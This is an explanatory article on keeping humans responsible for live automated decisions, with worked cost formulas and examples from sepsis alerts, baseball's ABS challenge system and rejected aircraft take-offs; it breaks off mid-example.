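# Human oversight of AI decisions in live settings: sport, medicine and transport

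## What it means to keep a person responsible for a live decision

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an automated system while it works and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, but pilots and power-station operators were supervising automatic machinery long before. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. This definition covers decisions that leave time for deliberation, such as a judge's, and dynamic ones, such as those made while supervising self-driving cars.

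Live decisions are harder to oversee because the person has to notice a problem, understand it and act on it while events continue, usually without having all the facts. Under those conditions, requiring a human to make the final decision may improve the outcome, or it may only provide someone to blame.

### Four decisions

A baseball umpire has to call a pitch a ball or a strike almost as soon as it reaches the catcher. Cameras can track the same pitch, and software can compare its path with the strike zone. The manager has longer, a minute or so, to decide whether to take out a tiring pitcher while the other manager watches. He may have a model's estimate of how the next few batters will do against that pitcher.

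On a hospital ward, software that reads patients' records alerts a clinician when it calculates that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patient may look well. The clinician can start treatment, order tests, or carry on with the patient she is already seeing.

A pilot accelerating down a runway hears a loud bang and has to either abandon the take-off or continue it. The crew has already calculated a decision speed, known as V1. According to *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, once the aircraft has passed V1 the crew must continue the take-off unless the aircraft turns out to be unable to get airborne.

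These settings are live, in that events continue while the person thinks, so waiting is itself a choice with a downside. The decision window is the time between the first usable sign that a decision is needed and the moment when acting no longer helps. It may last a few seconds for the pilot and much longer for the clinician, though she cannot see when it will close and has other patients meanwhile. A setting is fast when the window is short compared with the time a person needs to make sense of what is happening. Some settings also have a safe fallback, a state in which the system can wait for a person without adding much danger. A self-driving car can often stop, and baseball stops by itself between pitches, but an aircraft near V1 has no safe fallback.

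The settings are also partly observable, which means that somebody has to infer some of the facts that matter to the decision. *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, a human-factors case study for flight crews, cites an analysis by the US Federal Aviation Administration and industry of 74 rejected take-offs that ended in a runway overrun. In some of them, the crew was unsure whether the aircraft could fly, or noticed bangs and vibrations that it could not identify and that analysts later attributed to engine stall or failure. The sample includes only stops that went badly, so it cannot show how often crews misread such signs, but it does show that a pilot may have to act on a noise without knowing its cause. Sometimes the person and the system each hold private information, meaning facts that the other lacks. The nurse may know that a patient has just run up the stairs, while the software has a trend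 in the blood results that nobody has looked at yet.

Only the manager's decision is fully competitive. If he always follows the model, an opponent who can guess its output can prepare for it. Opponents also gain when he hesitates. Medicine and transport usually have no opponent. An infection, for example, does not change its behaviour in response to a new hospital alarm. However, Gaube and colleagues do count deliberate attacks among the risks of AI systems. The umpire's position is in between, because he has no stake in the result but catchers work hard to make balls look like strikes.

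### In the loop, on the loop and fully automatic

A person is in the loop when she must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. She is on the loop when the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, draws the same distinction between approving an output and monitoring a process. A decision is fully automatic when it takes effect without anyone approving it or being able to stop it.

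A person in the loop must act before the system's proposal takes effect, whereas a person on the loop must act to stop it. The difference matters a good deal in live settings, where people often do nothing because they are busy, confused or have not noticed. If nobody answers a sepsis alert, the patient goes untreated, but an automatic braking system brakes unless someone interrupts it. Neither default is safe in every case, and the choice depends on whether a wrong action or a missed one would do more harm.

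*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater machines, sets out a finer scale with ten levels of automation. At level one the person does everything. Over the next three levels the computer offers options, then narrows them, then suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is the in-the-loop arrangement. At level six the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. Above that, the computer acts on its own and tells the person less and less, until at level ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

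A single number can't show, though, that a system does one part of a job entirely and another part not at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The sepsis software gathers and analyses with little human help, while the clinician chooses and acts. Camera tracking also gathers and analyses information about a pitch, and the league can then decide whether the software or the umpire makes the call. On many airliners, the pilot chooses to stop and closes the throttles, and the brakes then come on automatically.

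Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. A clinician who once examined the patient and read the chart before suspecting sepsis now starts from an automated score. She still chooses, but with a different and quite possibly less detailed understanding of the patient.

Critics say the scale wrongly suggests that more automation must always mean less human control, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the published levels. Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of people running complex industrial processes, report that human-factors models had little success in predicting performance in that setting. The levels are useful for describing who does what, but someone has to try a given arrangement to find out whether it works.

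### Authority on paper and oversight in practice

Formal authority is the right, on paper, to accept or reject what a system proposes. Effective oversight is human involvement that can improve outcomes in practice. Formal authority is much more common, probably because an organisation can create it with one sentence in a manual.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It reserves "meaningful" for active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to a formality or symbolic gesture. Oversight is "effective" if it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer and more reliable.

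A person can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Client advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when an override was proper. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. These advisers did not have to decide within seconds, as people overseeing decisions on a runway may have to, so there is little reason to expect formal authority alone to be enough there.

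In a milder case, police in Durham, England, began using a tool in 2017 that estimated a suspect's risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. When people rely this heavily on a recommendation, the decision can be automatic for most purposes even though a person is formally responsible for it. The EDPS proposes that organisations in this position treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and build their safeguards accordingly.

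In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions the person would need to meet.

The person needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if her stop button is broken, or if she has a right to object but everyone ignores objections. The wrong crew member can also have this power. Code7700's *Abort Authority*, a page on a website for professional pilots, warns of confusion when a first officer has his hands on the power levers but no authority to abandon the take-off.

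A person responsible for a live decision needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk and when to take it. This knowledge can be imperfect. A pilot needs some idea of whether the aircraft will fly, but she doesn't need to know which part of the engine has failed.

Self-control, in this account, is the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Drink, lack of sleep or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind is bound to wander. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but replaces self-control with agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate, and elsewhere dwells on operators' fear of what their employer will do if they override it. A nurse at four in the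 morning might lack self-control because of being too tired to weigh an alert, or lack agency because of being too worried about a reprimand to dismiss it.

The overseer must also have fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk with due regard for everyone else's interests. The EDPS's example of failure is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff understood enough to override it and in theory had the power to, but management rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper review. Sport differs because it can make use of partisan intentions. A manager wants to win, which nobody would accept in an umpire, but that motive is useful in a challenge system, which lets participants send a limited number of decisions for review. A batter has every reason to challenge wrongly called strikes, and the other side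 can challenge wrongly called balls.

A person can meet the conditions even when acting very quickly. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker. But a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and if the option to override lasts only a split second, the person may have no power at all.

One reason for caution about this framework is that it rests on conceptual argument, not on an experiment. Another is that it depends heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional because contexts differ, and they leave open how much is enough. That is fair, but as a result two people can agree on all four conditions and still disagree about whether a particular clinician meets them.

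The framework's conditions also concern the person's position, whereas the EDPS looks at results, and in a single case one can be good and the other bad. A pilot may satisfy every condition, stop for good reasons and still run off a runway that was wetter than anyone had reported. Another may fail to meet the conditions but guess correctly. An organisation can check the conditions in advance, but to measure the person's effect on outcomes it needs many decisions and some estimate of how they would have gone without the person.

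Keeping a person responsible for a live decision also requires deciding what improvement that person is meant to bring. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects errors and leaves good outputs alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. A flight crew might be excellent at taking over when the autopilot fails but poor at noticing when it is slightly wrong.

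Some oversight can happen outside the decision window. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people watch performance across many cases and redesign or retrain the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A hospital could decide not to have clinicians check each alert before it goes out and still have a team check every week whether the alerts are any good.

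### Three meanings of "responsible"

When an airline says that the captain is responsible for the take-off, it may mean that deciding whether to stop or go is her job, that she deserves blame if she gets it wrong, or that a court could hold her or the airline liable. People often switch between these meanings, and a lot of bad policy on oversight seems to be accepted as a result.

One kind of responsibility is having the task, and putting a person's name on a rota is enough to create it. Gaube and colleagues insist that an organisation has to designate particular people for oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. In their radiology example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the AI's performance.

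Under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use, a person is morally responsible for something if and only if she has causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of her situation, and self-control. These are three of their four conditions for effective oversight, so they conclude that an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. It follows that a person who cannot oversee effectively because she lacks the power, the facts or the capacity to pay attention is not to blame for the failure, even if the manual makes her responsible. The Robodebt clerk who could have checked and did not can be blamed, and so can his managers, since the definition lets several people be responsible for the same thing.

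Legal liability follows its own rules. An employer, for example, may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything blameworthy. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition as a blueprint for the law, because legal definitions of responsibility vary across areas of law, legal systems and legal cultures. A person who is responsible in any of the three senses can also be accountable, which means having a duty to explain a decision and bear consequences for it.

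Problems arise when an organisation assigns someone the task of oversight and assumes that they also have everything else the role requires. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. The result can be a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the conditions for fair blame for a harm, or a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

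### What older automation can teach

Many of the best-documented failures of oversight in transport involve automation that follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. The Boeing 737 MAX had one such system, MCAS, which adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and could push the nose down unexpectedly. The EDPS, which counts both rule-based systems and AI as automated decision-making, cites the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019 as a case in which pilots with limited information and inadequate training hesitated or struggled to override the system. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* had already described the underlying problem in 1983, reporting that over the previous 15 years automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

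The lessons about authority from systems that follow fixed rules also apply to neural networks, because they concern the situation of the person overseeing the system. A pilot with seconds to find out why the nose is dropping faces the same problem whether a fixed rule or a neural network issued the command. The same is true of an operator who is bored or whose manager punishes overrides.

Lessons about catching errors carry over less well. A fixed rule always gives the same output for the same inputs, so investigators can trace a failure and instructors can rehearse it in a simulator. Gaube and colleagues point out that today's AI systems are probabilistic and opaque, that their performance can drift over time, and that some carry out many steps on their own. It is much harder to give a clinician a list of the ways a learned sepsis model goes wrong, and the list may be out of date within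 a year.

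## When a human check improves the decision

A person who checks a system's output can correct its mistakes, but she can also reverse outputs that were right, and everyone has to wait while she decides. Whether the check helps depends on how these effects add up over many decisions.

### The net gain from review

Suppose a system gets a share e of decisions wrong, and each wrong outcome costs L, measured in money, runs, harm to patients or whatever suits the setting. A reviewer catches and corrects a share d of the errors, which saves e·d·L per decision on average. The system gets the other 1 − e of decisions right, but the reviewer wrongly reverses a share f of those, which costs (1 − e)·f·L. If the delay costs c per decision, the net gain from review is

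e·d·L − (1 − e)·f·L − c

A hypothetical reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct outputs. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, then in 1,000 decisions she corrects 30 of its 50 errors and wrongly reverses 19 of its 950 correct outputs. The net result is 11 fewer wrong outcomes. Ignoring delay, that is a gain of 0.011L per decision, where L is the loss from one wrong outcome.

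If engineers improve the system until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 12 errors in 1,000 decisions and spoils between 19 and 20 correct outputs. Her review raises the error rate from 2% to nearly 2.8% and loses about 0.008L per decision. She is as good at reviewing as before, but she has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil.

If review causes no delay, it breaks even when e = f/(d + f), which is about 3.2% for this reviewer. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and she still catches 60% of its errors, review is worthwhile only if she wrongly reverses fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs. If the system is wrong 0.1% of the time, that limit falls to about one correct output in 1,700. She could avoid wrongful reversals by approving everything, but then she would catch no errors and the organisation would incur c without any benefit.

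Delay can also cancel the benefit of review. For the system that is wrong 5% of the time, review stops being worthwhile once the harm from waiting (c) exceeds 1.1% of the harm from a wrong outcome (L). That might not matter for a loan application, but near the end of a decision window c can approach L, because an answer that comes too late may be as bad as a wrong one.

Both d and f can vary, although the formula treats them as fixed. A reviewer may catch more errors if she has information the system lacks, or fewer if she has stopped looking after long experience of a reliable system. It is also hard to measure f, because once a clinician has reversed a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened if she had followed it.

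### When one kind of error costs more

Wrong outcomes rarely all cost the same. A patient with untreated sepsis may die, whereas a false alarm may lead only to some unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics. If the errors that a reviewer catches cost L₁ each and the errors that she introduces cost L₂, the net gain becomes

e·d·L₁ − (1 − e)·f·L₂ − c

For the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, the relative harm of the errors she catches and the ones she introduces matters a lot. If the errors she catches are ten times as harmful, then, ignoring delay, review is worthwhile whenever the system is wrong more than about 0.3% of the time. The threshold rises to 25% if the errors she introduces are ten times as harmful.

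Whether a human check improves the decision depends partly on what the reviewer can change. In an invented example, a clinician can dismiss sepsis alerts but gets no prompt to look at anyone else. Of 1,000 patients, 50 are developing sepsis. The software sends alerts for 40 of them, and for 95 patients who are fine. The clinician correctly dismisses 57 of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses two of the true ones, so she gets 55 more decisions right than the software would have alone. But if missing a case of sepsis is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary set of tests, her two wrong dismissals outweigh the 57 sets of tests she avoided, and the patients would have been better off without the check.

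The answer reverses when fewer patients are sick. If five patients in 1,000 are developing sepsis and the error rates stay the same, the software produces about four true alerts and 100 false ones. The clinician avoids about 60 unnecessary sets of tests per 1,000 patients and misses, on average, one case of sepsis in every 5,000. Her check is clearly worth having, even if one missed case counts as much as 50 unnecessary sets of tests.

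Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out this kind of expected-value analysis for deciding whether a person or automation should detect failures. It requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both, the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones, and the probability that a failure is present to begin with. They used it to choose between the two, whereas the net-gain formula is for deciding whether one should check the other. The calculation is much the same, and they suggested also using their method to compare different modes of automation.

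### What experiments have found

Applying the formula requires evidence of how well people catch errors without adding their own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It narrowed 5,126 papers to 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Most of these experiments used older, non-generative AI.

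The results are expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But the combination did worse, on average, than whichever was better in each experiment, the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

A hospital that only compared clinicians who use an AI system with clinicians who don't would probably not notice if the AI alone did better than either group. It would see that clinicians did better with the AI and might conclude that the combination was best. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this comparison is still useful where full automation is ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. However, it can't show that the person improves the AI's decisions.

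People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

One group of experiments tested different tasks using the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every AI suggestion.

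In the formula, e was 27% in both tasks, so the difference must have come from d and f. People looking at birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors for accuracy to rise from 73% to 90%. People reading hotel reviews must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones for accuracy to fall to 69%, and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

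The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, human–AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. This is discouraging because designers often rely on them to help people catch errors.

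These averages combine very different experiments, and the results varied widely. They also depend on which tasks researchers chose to study and which aspects of performance they measured. A negative average is a reason to test a particular check before relying on it, but it can't show that a check on sepsis alerts or runway decisions would fail.

The same team has since run a much larger review of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

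Only 171 of those effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most of this research therefore can't show whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance, and the minority that can may be unusual in other ways. AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal reliability study. Still, much more capable AI systems produced a strikingly similar pattern. People working with better systems still seem to have trouble knowing when not to intervene.

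### Sending only some decisions for review

A reviewer can improve decisions by checking only the difficult cases. In the earlier example, the system was wrong in 20 decisions out of 1,000, and a full check made things worse. Suppose 16 of those errors fall among 100 difficult cases that the system can identify in advance. If the reviewer checks only those 100, and is as accurate on them as on the rest, she corrects between nine and ten errors and spoils fewer than two correct outputs. This reduces the total number of errors, and the other 900 decisions go ahead without delay.

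Learning-to-defer algorithms are designed to make this selection automatically. Developers train the system on past cases, including the decisions people made in them, so that it learns both to make decisions and to hand over the cases in which a person would probably do better. Handing over a case therefore depends on how accurate the person is likely to be, as well as on how unsure the system is. If the system is right about 70% of the time on a certain kind of scan, it should keep the scan if the radiologist is right about 60% of the time, but hand it over if she is right about 90% of the time. In general, the system should defer when the reduction in the chance of error, multiplied by L, is greater than the loss from the delay.

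A system that chooses which cases to hand to a person needs good records of human decisions on similar cases, and those records can go out of date when staff change. A person who sees only the hardest cases may also perform differently from one who sees a normal mixture. The system may not flag an unfamiliar case for handover. In a live setting, handing over a case makes sense only if the person has time to take over or the system has a safe fallback while it waits.

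The meta-analyses offer only indirect evidence for this approach. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 review, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better of the two. These comparisons were exploratory, though, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

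In a challenge system, the participants choose which decisions get reviewed. Because they want to win, they also have a reason to challenge correct decisions, so these systems usually limit the number of challenges or penalize failed ones.

### Baseball's Automated Ball-Strike system

In 2026, Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced a system that lets players challenge ball and strike calls. The umpire calls every pitch, and the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) uses cameras to make the final ruling on challenged calls. Here a machine reviews a human's decision, the reverse of the sepsis example. The 2026 season therefore shows how people choose which decisions to send for review, but not how well they catch a machine's errors.

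The *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, MLB's statistics site, sets out the rules for challenging a call. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge, without help from managers or coaches. They must do so immediately, usually by tapping their cap or helmet. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one each time it is wrong. The strike zone is a rectangle as wide as home plate that runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height.

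The ABS ruling defines which calls count as correct, so d is effectively 1 and f is effectively 0, apart from any small errors in tracking the ball. The remaining drawback is mostly delay. A review takes roughly 15 seconds, according to Capurso in *Numbers Behind MLB's New ABS Challenge System*. At a little over four challenges a game, reviews add about a minute.

Challenging every reviewable call would take more than half an hour a game, at 15 seconds per review. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, collected 143,126 such calls from 983 games, or about 146 a game. MLB could avoid the delay by having the machine make every call. Korea's professional league has done this since 2024, according to Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*. They cite research that attributes MLB's preference for challenges partly to a wish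 to preserve gamesmanship.

Over the 2026 regular season, players challenged 10,557 calls and the automated ball-strike system (ABS) reversed 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to KSL, a news outlet in Utah. Catchers' challenges succeeded most often and pitchers' least often.

| Who challenged | Challenges | Share successful |
|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 5,610 | 59% |
| Batters | 4,765 | 49% |
| Pitchers | 182 | 40% |
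| All | 10,557 | 54% |

The catchers' figure in this table differs from the published one. The Los Angeles Times gives 5,792 challenges for catchers, 4,765 for batters and 182 for pitchers. But the figures for catchers and batters already add up to 10,557, so they must include the pitchers' challenges. The 5,792 almost certainly covers everyone on the fielding side, which would leave 5,610 for catchers alone.

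The success rates support this. If batters won 49% of their challenges, the fielding side as a whole must have won about 58%, so the published 59% fits catchers alone. The same thing happens in the Associated Press article *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, which covers the first two rounds of the playoffs. Batters' 51 challenges and catchers' 70 add up to the total of 121, although a pitcher also made one.

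Catchers may challenge calls more successfully than batters and pitchers because they watch the pitch from directly behind the plate, while batters see it from the side and pitchers are still moving after throwing. However, success rates also depend on which calls people challenge. A catcher who challenges only obvious mistakes will have a better record than one with equally good eyesight who also challenges close calls.

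Players let many wrong calls stand. Lee and colleagues found that players challenged 5.03% of the 146,725 calls they could have challenged. A low rate is not a problem in itself, since most of the calls were presumably right. But even when a call was wrong by between one and three inches, batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of the time, and fielders about 31% to 65%. Cameras measured those distances, while the players had only a glimpse of the ball.

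Review may also affect calls that nobody challenges. Lee and colleagues compared umpires' calls in 2026 with those of the previous 11 seasons. On pitches just outside the strike zone, umpires wrongly called strikes 33% to 51% less often, depending on the type of pitch. On pitches just inside the zone, they wrongly called balls no less often than before, and 36% more often on changeups (a type of slow pitch). Umpires seem to have become more reluctant to call strikes, and their ability to tell balls from strikes seems to have mostly followed its earlier trend.

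MLB changed the official strike zone at the same time, so some of the shift may be unrelated to challenges. Umpires did adjust their calls for a while near the edge where ABS had just overruled them, though the effect did not consistently last until their next game. If the possibility of review changes how people make decisions, then e in the net-gain formula partly depends on the review system, and measuring e before the system starts could be misleading.

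### When to use a challenge

A successful challenge gains G, the value of reversing the call, and the team keeps the challenge. A failed one costs K, the value of having that challenge later in the game. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from challenging is pG − (1 − p)K. This is positive when

p > K/(G + K)

Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues derived this rule for tennis in *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (2012), measuring G and K as changes in the probability of winning the match. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues applied the rule to baseball and measured G and K in expected runs, the average number of runs a team scores from a given situation.

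How sure a batter needs to be before challenging can vary widely, as two first-inning calls from 2026 show. Starling Marte took a called third strike with two outs and two runners on base. Reversing the call would have loaded the bases and gained 0.782 expected runs, while a failed challenge would have lost about 0.090. He needed only a 10.3% chance of success. He did not challenge, although the public tracking data placed the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe challenged the first pitch he saw, with two outs and nobody on base. He stood to gain 0.032 runs and to lose 0.085, so he needed to be at least 72.6% sure. He won the challenge, but that doesn't show that the decision was a good one.

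Losing a challenge hurts a team more when it has fewer left. With 0.10 runs at stake and no outs in the first inning, a home batter needs about a 47% chance of success to make a challenge worthwhile if his team has two left, and 61% if it has one. In June, Freddie Freeman of the Dodgers took a called third strike that he believed was a ball, but he couldn't challenge it because Andy Pages had used the team's last challenge on a clear strike moments earlier.

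K also falls as the game goes on, because fewer calls remain for which the team might need the challenge. Over the season, players made an average of about 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61% of them. In the ninth they made 1,366, more than in any other inning, and won 40%. The fall in K probably explains much of this change, so the lower success rate doesn't show that players lose their judgement under pressure. K is close to zero in the ninth, and it makes sense to challenge even a call that is probably right. If a successful challenge would gain 0.10 runs and keeping the challenge is worth only 0.01, a 10% chance of success is enough.

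Figures to mid-June from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* fit this explanation. In the ninth inning, teams with two challenges left won 36.3% of their challenges and teams with one left won 45.7%, as expected if teams take more care with their last. Earlier innings showed no such consistent difference, however. Lee and colleagues also found that the number of challenges left had only a modest effect on players' decisions overall, so players seem to respond more to the end of the game than to the finer details of the theory.

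The 40% is an average, so it does not show the lowest chance of success at which players were willing to challenge. Suppose two teams both challenge whenever they have at least a 30% chance of success. One gets three calls with chances of 90%, 80% and 40%, and can expect to win 70% of its challenges. The other follows the same rule but gets chances of 40%, 35% and 33%, and can expect to win 36%. A team with a respectable average may also be wasting some challenges on hopeless cases and offsetting those losses with obvious ones.

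We can infer a change in the threshold for challenging from a change in average success only if we assume that players face a similar mix of calls throughout. Abramitzky and colleagues made this assumption explicitly because they had data only on challenged points. Success in their sample fell from 38.7% in regular games to 26.5% in tiebreaks, which decide a tied set and leave few later points to save a challenge for. They estimated that players challenged too rarely but still gained 97% of the possible benefit. The assumption is harder to justify in baseball. For example, relief pitchers usually finish games, and their pitches may be harder to judge.

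Pipping-Gamón and colleagues could also look at the calls that nobody challenged. They used the first half of the season to develop a policy based on the threshold rule, then applied it to the 983 games played after the All-Star break. The policy made more challenges than the players did (6.14 a game, compared with 4.59) and won a smaller share of them (43.8%, compared with 54.7%). But it recovered 0.536 expected runs a game across both teams, 18.5% more than the players' 0.452, because it challenged more often when there was a lot to gain.

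The improvement is only about one run every 12 games, and it depends on a model of how accurately players see the ball. The calculation also assumes that reversing a call would not change the rest of the game, which in reality it would. Even so, the result casts doubt on judging players by their success rates. The Dodgers' manager, Dave Roberts, banned Pages from challenging during the playoffs. Pages had won 11 of his 25 challenges in the regular season, or 44%, almost exactly the policy's success rate. The clear strike in June is better evidence against him than that percentage.

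The rule is different for a clinician deciding which alerts to investigate. A baseball team keeps its challenge if it is right, but a clinician uses up the time either way. She should investigate only if her chance of being right (p) times the gain (G) is greater than the loss (K), so p must be above K/G. With 0.10 to gain and 0.09 to lose, she would need a 90% chance of being right, while a player would need 47%. Because baseball returns successful challenges, it is worthwhile for players to question a call even when they are only moderately confident that it was wrong.

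## Whether the person has time to act

A baseball game stops for about 15 seconds while the cameras check a challenged pitch, but an aircraft on its take-off run keeps accelerating while the crew works out what a warning means. The crew may therefore reach the right answer too late to use it.

### The time budget

Before a person can change the outcome, she has to detect that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. All of this has to fit inside the decision window, W:

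t(detect) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ W

Once the total exceeds W, her accuracy no longer matters, and the delay does as much harm in the net-gain formula as a wrong outcome.

US regulations define V1 as the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first stopping action, such as braking, and still stop in the distance available. The pilot must therefore decide before reaching V1. If a business jet has a V1 of 130 knots and gains 5 knots every second, W is three seconds for a warning that appears at 115 knots.

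Albright (2019), writing for other pilots on Code7700, allows a sharp crew one second for each step. The speeds below follow from his timings.

| How the crew makes the decision | Time before stopping begins | Speed by then |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot who notices the problem also stops the aircraft | 2 seconds | 125 knots |
| One pilot calls out the problem, and the other evaluates the call and stops | 3 seconds | 130 knots |
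| The first officer notices and calls out, the captain looks up, evaluates and orders a stop, and the first officer carries it out | 5 seconds | 140 knots |

The captain's review delays the stop, so it begins 10 knots too fast instead of with time to spare. Albright calculates that a fully loaded Gulfstream GV on a runway of the minimum permitted length comes to rest with just over 400 feet left if it begins to stop at 130 knots. If it begins two seconds later, it needs another 500 feet and runs off the end.

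Removing a step helps only if the remaining person can do the job. In a Boeing simulator study that Albright cites, crews had the least runway left when the first officer both called for the stop and carried it out. Boeing recommended that captains do both. Albright disagrees and would give a well-trained first officer the authority to stop.

A designer also needs to know how long the slower responses take, because a crew that takes three seconds on average will miss a three-second window about half the time. Hurrying people can also make their decisions worse. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and reported a heavier workload. Showing them more of the system's reasoning improved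 their accuracy.

### Inagaki's model of the rejected take-off

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, used probability theory to ask who should decide what to do when an engine-failure warning goes off during take-off. In his paper in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, eds., 1999), he reports that crews rejected about one take-off in 3,000, and that about one rejected take-off in 1,000 ended in an overrun. In 58% of the overruns, the crew had begun to stop at a speed above V1.

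In the model, the warning is sometimes false. Pilots need time to recognise it, analyse the situation and act. They may mistake a false warning for a real one, or the reverse, or be unable to tell which it is. The consequences of a wrong or late decision depend on the situation.

Inagaki compares the expected loss when each of three deciders responds to the warning. L(AS) is the loss with an automated system. L(TP) is the loss with a pilot who, when unsure, trusts the warning and treats the engine as failed. L(DP) is the loss with a pilot who, when unsure, distrusts the warning and treats the engine as working.

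| When the warning comes | Expected costs | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | L(DP) < L(TP) ≤ L(AS) | The pilot |
| Nearer V1 | L(DP) < L(TP), with L(AS) in no fixed position | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when only the automation can begin to stop in time | L(DP) < L(TP), with L(AS) in no fixed position | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when nobody can begin to stop in time | L(AS) < L(DP) < L(TP) | The automation, which continues the take-off |

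A simplified example with invented figures shows why the answer changes. Suppose 70% of warnings are genuine. Far below V1, a needless stop does 10 units of harm, while stopping a few seconds late for a real failure does only 1, because plenty of runway remains. Automation that stops at every warning does an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm per warning. A pilot who carries on until she is sure, and always finds out in time, does an average of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units.

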